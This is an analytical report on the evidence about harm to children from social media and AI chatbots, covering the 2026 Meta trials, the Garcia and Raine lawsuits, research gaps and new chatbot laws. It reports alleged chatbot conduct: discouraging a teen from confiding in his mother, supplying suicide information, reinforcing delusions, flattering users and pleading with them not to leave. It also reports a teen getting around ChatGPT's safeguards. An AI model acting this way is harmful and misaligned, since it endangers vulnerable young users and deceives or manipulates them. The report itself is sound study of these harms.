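The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes an internal presentation from August 2022 in which Meta's staff reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week behaved in ways associated with problematic use. About 7.4% used it so late that they were probably losing sleep. These figures describe behaviour on the app, so they avoid some weaknesses of questionnaires. However, Meta chose the definition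 of problematic use, and a teenager can be online at 1 am without finding it hard to stop.

According to a 2019 document, 26% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers" (adults who appeared to be seeking out children) belonged to teenagers. A private chat with a bot does not carry this danger of connecting children with such adults.

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified in New Mexico, has also publicised a 2021 internal survey in which about one in eight Instagram users under 16 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Meta's public reports measure the prevalence of content that breaks its rules, which leaves out messages that frighten a teenager but that no moderator classifies as a violation. An expert for the state testified that those reports assess Meta's ability to detect problems, not how common the problems are.

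Lawyers choose the most damaging pages from a very large number of documents, and companies publish the research that makes them look good, so neither selection is a fair summary of what Meta's researchers found over the years.

### The 2026 trials over social media

The first social media addiction case to reach an American jury concerned a 20-year-old Californian known as Kaley, or K.G.M. She started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, and testified that she used to run to the school bathroom to check her likes. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), Meta and Google pointed to medical records indicating abuse at home and to her therapist's notes, which never listed social media as a factor in her problems.

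In March 2026 the jurors found that the companies' conduct was a "substantial factor", which in California means a contribution that is more than remote or trivial. They did not have to decide whether the companies had created her depression and anxiety. They awarded her $6 million, with Meta to pay 70%.

The judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her view that there was "substantial evidence" that design features had caused the harm, whatever content Kaley saw. That means a reasonable jury could have reached this conclusion, not necessarily that Kuhl would have reached it herself. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that both companies appealed in July.

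The day before, a jury in New Mexico reached a much larger verdict. It found that Meta had misled the public about the safety of its platforms, but it was not asked whether Instagram makes teenagers depressed. To set the penalty, jurors estimated how many under-18s in the state had used a platform because nobody had properly informed them of the risks. They settled on 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, or $375 million.

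The judge in the same case took up that question in a second phase and ruled in August that Meta had substantially contributed to a youth mental health crisis. Under New Mexico's definition, a cause must be a significant link to a harm but need not be the only explanation for it. Meta's experts testified that studies had not definitively established that social media causes mental health problems. The judge found their approach too restrictive and preferred the state's experts, who had weighed the evidence as a whole.

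One of them, Zachary Ward, estimated that 26% of young people in New Mexico with symptoms of depression would not have had them without social media. If 30% of young people have such symptoms and symptom scores follow a bell curve, removing 26% of the cases would require an average improvement of about 0.24 standard deviations. Trials in which adults gave up social media suggest an improvement of 0.05 to 0.2, so Ward's estimate is high, though not absurd for teenagers. He based it on a state survey and published research, and its accuracy depends on how well he adjusted for other differences between heavy and lighter users.

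| Case | Question | Answer | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| K.G.M., Los Angeles jury | Were the companies a substantial factor in one woman's harm? | Yes, $6 million | Whether she would have been well without them |
| New Mexico, jury | Did Meta mislead the public, and how many under-18s did this affect? | Yes, $375 million | Whether its platforms damaged mental health |
| New Mexico, judge | Did Meta contribute to a public nuisance? | Yes, $567 million and new safety measures | Which individual children it harmed |
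| State attorneys general, federal court | None, because Meta settled | Up to $17.1 billion | All the disputed facts |

Meta has said it will appeal the New Mexico judge's ruling, according to PBS News. The last case in the table ended in August, days into the trial. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that Meta settled with 52 attorneys general, denied the allegations and agreed to change its apps for teenagers. About $5 billion of the settlement total depends on rival platforms accepting similar terms. The court approved the deal the day it was announced, as PPC Land reports, but claims by individuals and school districts continue.

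These outcomes are a poor guide to how the roughly 2,000 other claims linked to Kaley's would end, because companies have reason to settle the cases they fear most and plaintiffs can withdraw the ones they expect to lose. In May, Meta settled a federal case three weeks before trial, according to Claims Journal (2026). The second plaintiff due for trial in Los Angeles, a boy from Florida, settled with Google, TikTok and Snap but dropped his claims against Meta without payment, the Daily Journal reports.

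### Garcia, Raine and later lawsuits against chatbot companies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, that October. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises her allegations that he formed an intense bond with one of the app's characters, withdrew from his offline life and came to see the chatbot as a girlfriend or lover.

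Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She declined at that stage to treat the output as speech, and she allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product in challenging its design. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling did not test them. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury weighed the evidence in her case.

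Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in autumn 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from telling his mother how he felt and gave him information about suicide. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened.

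On the day Adam's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In its formal answer in November 2025, it denied causing his death. It said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used it, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms by getting around ChatGPT's safeguards. It also accused the parents of quoting the chats selectively, and gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

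Many more cases have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that helped bring the Raine case, had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California before it added four in October 2026. Many of the earlier complaints are now part of a single coordinated proceeding, and courts have not yet considered most of the claims. One of the new complaints concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026).

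Eight states also sued OpenAI that month, and Florida had done so in June. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, much as New Mexico alleged against Meta. If their cases follow the same course, a jury could penalise OpenAI for misleading parents without deciding whether ChatGPT contributed to anyone's death.

### Teenagers' posts and doctors' reports of delusions

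Teenagers' own accounts cover more ordinary trouble than court cases, which begin with a catastrophe. But Namvarpour and colleagues selected their Reddit posts in a way that favoured problems. They started with 895,600 posts from 260 communities about AI and scored each for keywords, with extra points for combinations such as attachment and distress. About 1% scored high enough to be kept. A language model then picked out posts that seemed to come from 13-to-17-year-olds, based on cues such as mentions of school or parents. Nobody verified the writers' ages, and in a test the model missed about a quarter of the posts it should have kept.

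A model also extracted the quotations, with instructions to prioritise subjects such as dependence and difficulty stopping, so the results cannot show how many teenagers are dependent on companions. The study is more useful for the particular experiences it records, such as role-play that turned romantic or sexual against the user's wishes.

Doctors have described patients whose delusions began or worsened while they were using a chatbot. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a review of documented cases that distinguishes four roles for the chatbot. The chatbot may trigger new symptoms, reinforce existing ones, help develop a delusional story over many exchanges, or become the subject of the delusion, as when someone believes it is conscious and persecuting them. These cases come to light because a patient became seriously ill and someone asked about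 AI, so the review would not include patients whom a chatbot talked out of a strange idea.

One of the most detailed case reports, *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre and colleagues, 2025), describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged this belief. But she was also taking prescription stimulants and had gone without sleep, and both can contribute to psychosis. She recovered with treatment but relapsed three months later, after stopping her antipsychotic medication, restarting the stimulants and continuing to use chatbots heavily. Because these factors overlapped, the relapse does not show how much the chatbot contributed.

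### Whether a chat log makes causation easier to show

A chat log preserves what the child wrote, what the product replied and usually when. Lawyers can point to the message in which a boy disclosed a plan and to the product's reply. This makes it much easier to establish what the product did, and whether it did so after a warning, than it is with a record like Molly Russell's Instagram history. That history recorded what she saved and liked, but not what she thought of it, and the posts came from many people, none of whom was addressing her.

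Records of flagged messages may make it easier to show what a company could have known about a user. In a case about a mass shooting, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That argument is harder to make when the company's software has flagged a user's messages hundreds of times, although an automatic flag does not mean that any employee read them.

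The chat log is much less useful for showing what would have happened without the chatbot. The Raines count 1,275 times that ChatGPT mentioned suicide, and OpenAI counts more than 100 times that it suggested seeking help. Both counts could be right, since a reply that urges someone to call a crisis line usually mentions suicide. The child's messages may also describe earlier suffering, which the defence can cite as another possible cause. The log leaves out events outside the chat, such as what happened at school that day.

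Researchers could send a child's messages to another version of the chatbot to see whether it would have replied more safely. This would only work for one reply at a time, because a child who received a different answer would have written something different next.

Researchers would learn more by comparing the logs of children who came to harm with those of equally distressed children who did not. Without that comparison, almost anything in a log can look ominous after a death. Nguyen and colleagues studied 114 conversations with Character.AI or Replika donated by 110 adults, excluding pure role-play. They found signs of emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support or deferring to the chatbot's judgement, in 63% of the conversations, and visible harm in 10.5%. The donors were volunteers, and harm can occur without appearing in the text. Still, if most conversations with companions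 contain such signs, their presence in the log of a child who died does little to explain the death. A reply that encouraged the child to hide a suicide plan would be much stronger evidence.

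## Why evidence about children arrives after the products

Researchers who want to study children need consent, money and often the company's cooperation, and the product may have changed by the time they have all three. They can't compel a company to hand over a child's chat log, as a court can after a death. Teenagers had been using social media in large numbers for about 20 years before researchers organised a large trial of reducing its use among healthy adolescents. Lawmakers have already begun to regulate chatbots, although ChatGPT is only four years old.

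### Two timelines

| Milestone | Social media | Years after Facebook's launch | Chatbots | Years after ChatGPT's launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | February 2004 | 0 | November 2022 | 0 |
| Use by most teenagers | Late 2006 | Nearly 3 | 2023 | 1 or less |
| Early cohort result | 2015 | About 11 | None on modern chatbots | More than 4 |
| First large trial in healthy minors | Autumn 2026 | About 22½ | None | More than 4 |
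| First major law | October 2023 | Nearly 20 | October 2025 | Nearly 3 |

Some of these dates are judgement calls. In late 2006 a Pew survey found that just over half of American teenagers who were online used a social networking site, though mostly MySpace. For AI, Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, cite a 2023 report by Ofcom, the British regulator, in which four in five UK teenagers used some generative AI tool. The 2015 cohort result is a study of social comparison and depression by Jacqueline Nesi and Mitchell Prinstein, but others had followed teenagers' instant messaging earlier. The laws are Britain's Online Safety Act and California's SB 243. (American privacy rules for under-13s are older than Facebook.)

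Lawmakers had at least eight years of cohort results on social media before the first major law, but they began regulating chatbots before any cohort study of children's use of modern chatbots had appeared. Huang and colleagues' 2024 Chinese study mostly measured dependence on voice assistants, and Maheux's study was still unpublished in October 2026.

If chatbot research followed the social media timetable, an early cohort result would appear around the end of 2033, and the first large trial would start in mid-2045. A child who was 13 when ChatGPT launched would then be about 35. But running a trial takes very little of that time. The IRL trial in Bradford restricts social media for six weeks, and its researchers expect to finish their analysis about a year after registering it. Most of the two decades in the social media timetable passed before anyone set out to run such a trial.

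### Consent forms and false birthdays

Research on children normally requires a parent's consent as well as the child's agreement. This can exclude the children researchers most want to reach. In the Australian survey, fewer than half of the parents whose child had used a companion knew about it. Many of those children would have to tell a parent they had used one in order to join a study of companions.

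Ethics committees also limit what a trial can do. Researchers can't give young children phones to study the effects, so they take the technology away instead. The UK government's *Feasibility Study of Methods and Data to Understand the Impact of Smartphones* (2025) warns that taking it away is not simply the reverse of giving it. Families may also not want to take part. Very few joined the Danish trial of going without screens, even among those who had said they were interested.

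Children under 13 are often missing from company data because most popular platforms set 13 as the minimum age. A 10-year-old who enters a false birth date appears in the records as a teenager or an adult. American privacy law gives companies a reason not to find out users' real ages, because they need a parent's consent to collect data from a child they know to be under 13. When companies work with outside researchers, they tend to exclude under-age users on privacy grounds, according to Mansfield and colleagues.

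### Studies that outlast the product

Winning a grant can take more than a year. Researchers must then get ethical and legal approval, collect several rounds of data and find a journal to publish the results. The UK government study estimates that the whole process can take four years or more, whereas TikTok passed 15 million British users in two years. The study was ready in May 2025, but DSIT did not publish it until January 2026.

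Unlike a car, a chatbot doesn't keep the same design long enough for safety tests to accumulate. Researchers who won funding in the month ChatGPT launched could be publishing their results about now, on models that few children still use. They might also have missed important changes in between, such as the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, which OpenAI withdrew within days.

Faster grants would help, but researchers would still have to wait for children to grow up. An 11-year-old who started confiding in a chatbot in 2023 will turn 18 in 2030, and nobody can measure the effect on adult friendships before then. Britain's best-known cohorts can't answer this question because their members were already about 33 and 23 when the government study appeared. Recruitment letters for a newer cohort study, Growing up in the 2020s, only went out in January 2025.

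Researchers have also lost time through poor measurement. One review of 126 studies of social media and risky behaviour, cited in the UK government study, found that only five of 235 measures of social media use came from recorded data, while most relied on what young people remembered. Chatbot researchers are repeating the problem by borrowing addiction scales and defining "companion" so differently that estimates of use range from 8% to 72%. Studies that measure different things can't easily be combined, so more surveys may add little.

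### What companies keep to themselves

Many social media posts are public, so researchers could study them without a company's help, at least until platforms restricted the software links that made this easy. Chatbot conversations are private, so the best records of children's use so far came from parents' monitoring software, and the study of 114 companion conversations relied on adults who volunteered theirs. A teenager who is willing to share their own problems may still hesitate to donate a log that also describes a friend's.

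Companies can learn far more than outside researchers because they routinely assign users at random to different versions of an app and compare how long people stay. Adding a question about mood would turn some of these tests into the experiments that outside researchers struggle to run. The UK government study reports that companies do little to examine their effects on children because the findings could attract regulators. The recent court trials may have made companies even more reluctant, since some of the most damaging evidence against Meta came from its own research.

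*Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) begins with the inquest into Molly Russell's death, which reached a conclusion while scientists were still debating whether digital technology causes such harm. The University of Cambridge summarises the paper's explanation as a cycle. Companies leave safety research to universities, which lack the data and money to produce good causal evidence quickly. Governments then find it harder to regulate, so companies have little reason to pay for the research. In June 2026, a British taskforce (Orben, Dommett and colleagues, 2026) concluded that poor access to platform data was still preventing critical research.

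Corporate secrecy explains the shortage of evidence about what children see and do online better than it explains the missing trial, for which lack of funding was probably a bigger obstacle. A trial that limits teenagers' social media use needs a phone app and some cooperative schools, but no data from Meta. The UK government study estimates that a randomised trial would cost £2 million to £4 million, about five times as much as analysing an existing cohort, and found that funders had concentrated on other methods.

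### What faster research would cost

The costs below are the British government study's estimates for a single project.

| Proposal | Cost | Has it begun? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask young people how they feel several times a day | £300,000–500,000 | Yes, for social media |
| Compare children before and after a new law | £500,000–1 million | Yes, for Australia's age limit |
| Add recorded app use to existing cohorts | £500,000–1.5 million | Pilots only |
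| Run a randomised trial | £2–4 million | Yes for social media, no large one for chatbots in children |
| Set up a public register of harms | No estimate | Only in part |
| Let panels decide when to start testing remedies | No estimate | Apparently not |

None of this is expensive by the industry's standards. The $375 million penalty that the New Mexico jury set for Meta would pay for dozens of trials.

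The cohort pilots rely on data donation, in which people use their legal right to a copy of their own data and pass it to researchers. Britain has funded a national service for this, and the Bradford cohort planned to try it with TikTok data in 2025. The same approach should work for chatbots that let users download their conversations. But researchers get only the data the company provides, and some TikTok files have covered just a few weeks.

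Mansfield and colleagues want researchers to agree on what they are measuring before they ask whether AI is harmful. They would first ask young people and developers how children encounter AI, then build a shared library of measures, classify harms by severity and write reviews that researchers keep up to date. Experiments with interventions such as content filters or digital literacy lessons would come later. They don't say what any of these proposals would cost, though the government study estimates that a single conventional review costs £250,000 to £400,000. Their plan would prevent much of the waste seen in social media research, but it would take time, and children are already using the products.

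Orben and Matias propose testing remedies while evidence of harm is still being gathered. Under their "minimum viable evidence" system, a panel of experts or members of the public would decide how much evidence is enough to begin testing. The threshold would be lower if a company obstructed research or hid its own safety tests. For example, a panel might ask a company to remove replies that plead with users not to leave for a random half of its teenage users, before there is proof that the replies cause dependence. Trials of a single design feature are cheaper and raise fewer ethical problems than trials that take away a whole technology.

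A remedy can be worth testing before there is enough evidence to impose it on everyone. From 2011 to 2021, South Korea barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 am. Mansfield and colleagues cite research suggesting that the ban had no effect. A trial in a few cities might have shown this in the first year.

However, trials are poor at finding rare harms. If an app contributed to a severe crisis in one teenager in 10,000 each year, a six-week trial with 4,000 pupils would have less than a 5% chance of including one case. This is the main argument for a register, to which families and doctors could report harms much as they report side effects of medicines. The Alan Turing Institute in London has an online harms observatory, but according to the government study, it has no link to health data. Hopkins and colleagues would go further and require companies to monitor and disclose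 harms after release. A register is better for spotting a problem than for measuring it, because reports tend to rise after news coverage and don't show how many children used the product safely.

### Whether to act before the evidence is in

In July 2026 the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry (AACAP) told parents that AI companions are not safe for children. Its leaflet *AI Chatbots* (2026) advises parents to strongly consider restricting or removing access, and to discourage teenagers from using companions until they are mature enough. Common Sense Media also advises against companions for anyone under 18. The AACAP leaflet cites no studies and relies largely on the developmental argument that children need practice with disagreement.

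Precaution can be justified without proof of harm. A 13-year-old who waits until 16 to try a companion can still try one then, but can't easily make up the practice missed by spending those years avoiding difficult friendships. Experiments with adults have found mostly brief relief from loneliness, so most children would probably lose little by waiting. An isolated teenager could lose a good deal more, especially one who has no trusted adult and would otherwise talk to nobody.

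The opposing case comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose funders include technology companies. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, accepts that recent child suicides show a need for regulation but objects to copying age checks, content restrictions and bans from social media policy. ITIF wants Congress to require phones and computers to have an optional "child flag", which parents could switch on once to tell every app that the user is under age. It also favours better parental controls, rules for conversations about suicide and more research funding.

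Australia's experience supports part of this argument, because most under-16s there kept using restricted platforms. The child flag also spares adults from proving their age, but it works only if a parent switches it on, and many parents don't know what their children are using. ITIF's advice not to "scapegoat sycophancy" is harder to accept. Controlled experiments have shown that flattery by a chatbot makes adults less willing to apologise, so this worry isn't left over from social media.

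AACAP and ITIF are closer than they seem. AACAP warns mainly about companions, while ITIF opposes banning all chatbots for minors, so a government could restrict Replika and still allow homework chatbots. But children also confide in homework chatbots. For that reason, JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), written for Virginia's legislature by its technology commission, rejects basing policy on the distinction between companions and other chatbots. It instead recommends design rules, such as less flattery by default and an easy exit from every chat. JCOTS accepts that the science is unsettled but thinks the severe cases justify acting now, provided the law also makes companies disclose more.

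### What the new laws would reveal

JCOTS reports that between January and the end of July 2026, legislators in more than 30 states introduced almost 100 chatbot bills, 16 of which became law. Many followed California's SB 243. The table compares that law with some of the alternatives.

| Measure | Status | Main rules for minors | Information it would produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | No sexually explicit material, and a break reminder every three hours | Annual counts of crisis referrals, from July 2027 |
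| Australia's codes | In force since March 2026 | Limits on sexual and self-harm material, with age checks | Little for researchers |
| New York's S 9051 | Passed by the legislature in June 2026 | No companions under 18 | No known research data |
| Federal GUARD Act | Proposed | No companions under 18, with age verification | None in JCOTS's summary |
| Federal KIDS Act | Passed by the House in June 2026 | Crisis resources, and a break reminder after three hours | None on chatbots in JCOTS's summary |
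| Federal SAFE BOTs Act | Proposed | Similar reminders and crisis rules | A four-year study of minors' mental health |
| Virginia's HB 635 | Under study | No companions capable of specified harms | Public incident lists, safety tests and quarterly figures |

California chose limits over a ban, but some of the limits will affect few children. American children who use AI typically spend about an hour a day on it, so most would never see a reminder that appears after three hours. The law also exempts some products, including certain smart speakers and video games. Several advocacy groups withdrew their support after industry won changes. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are still seeking wording that would exempt some of their key products.

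New York's bill and the GUARD Act are closer to AACAP's position. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports a maximum fine in New York of $25,000 per violation. How much such a ban achieves will depend on how it defines a companion. Based on the Australian survey, a ban limited to apps marketed as companions would directly affect at most about a fifth of the children who use chatbots for personal or social purposes.

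Australia's codes focus on harmful material and don't restrict ordinary companionship. The regulator can also order companies to answer safety questions, and Hopkins and colleagues cite findings from notices it sent to companion apps in October 2025. The US Federal Trade Commission sent similar orders to seven companies in September 2025. The answers can show whether a company tested its product on teenagers, but not whether the teenagers were worse off afterwards.

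California's annual count will narrow the gap only slightly. Like OpenAI's figures on hotline messages, it leaves out the crises a chatbot missed, and a rise could mean more distress or better detection. Researchers would learn more under Virginia's proposal, because they could compare incidents with the company's own safety tests. Requiring companies to let independent scorers check a random sample of anonymised chats with minors would be better still, but none of the measures in the table appears to include this.

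The SAFE BOTs Act would address the gap most directly, but a four-year study that started in 2027 would not finish until 2031. The bill would also block state laws on the same subjects. Congress is divided about how strict to be. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) describes overwhelming support for the House package. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators called the House package "toothless" and that a Senate committee has advanced four proposals of its own.

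*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate draft that would override state AI laws. A single national rule would be simpler for companies, but it would remove a useful natural experiment. While some states restrict chatbots and others do not, researchers can compare teenagers across state lines for perhaps £1 million. Companies may weaken the comparison by applying the strictest state's rules everywhere. The comparison also requires surveys that ask teenagers about chatbots before each law takes effect, and California's law has already taken effect.
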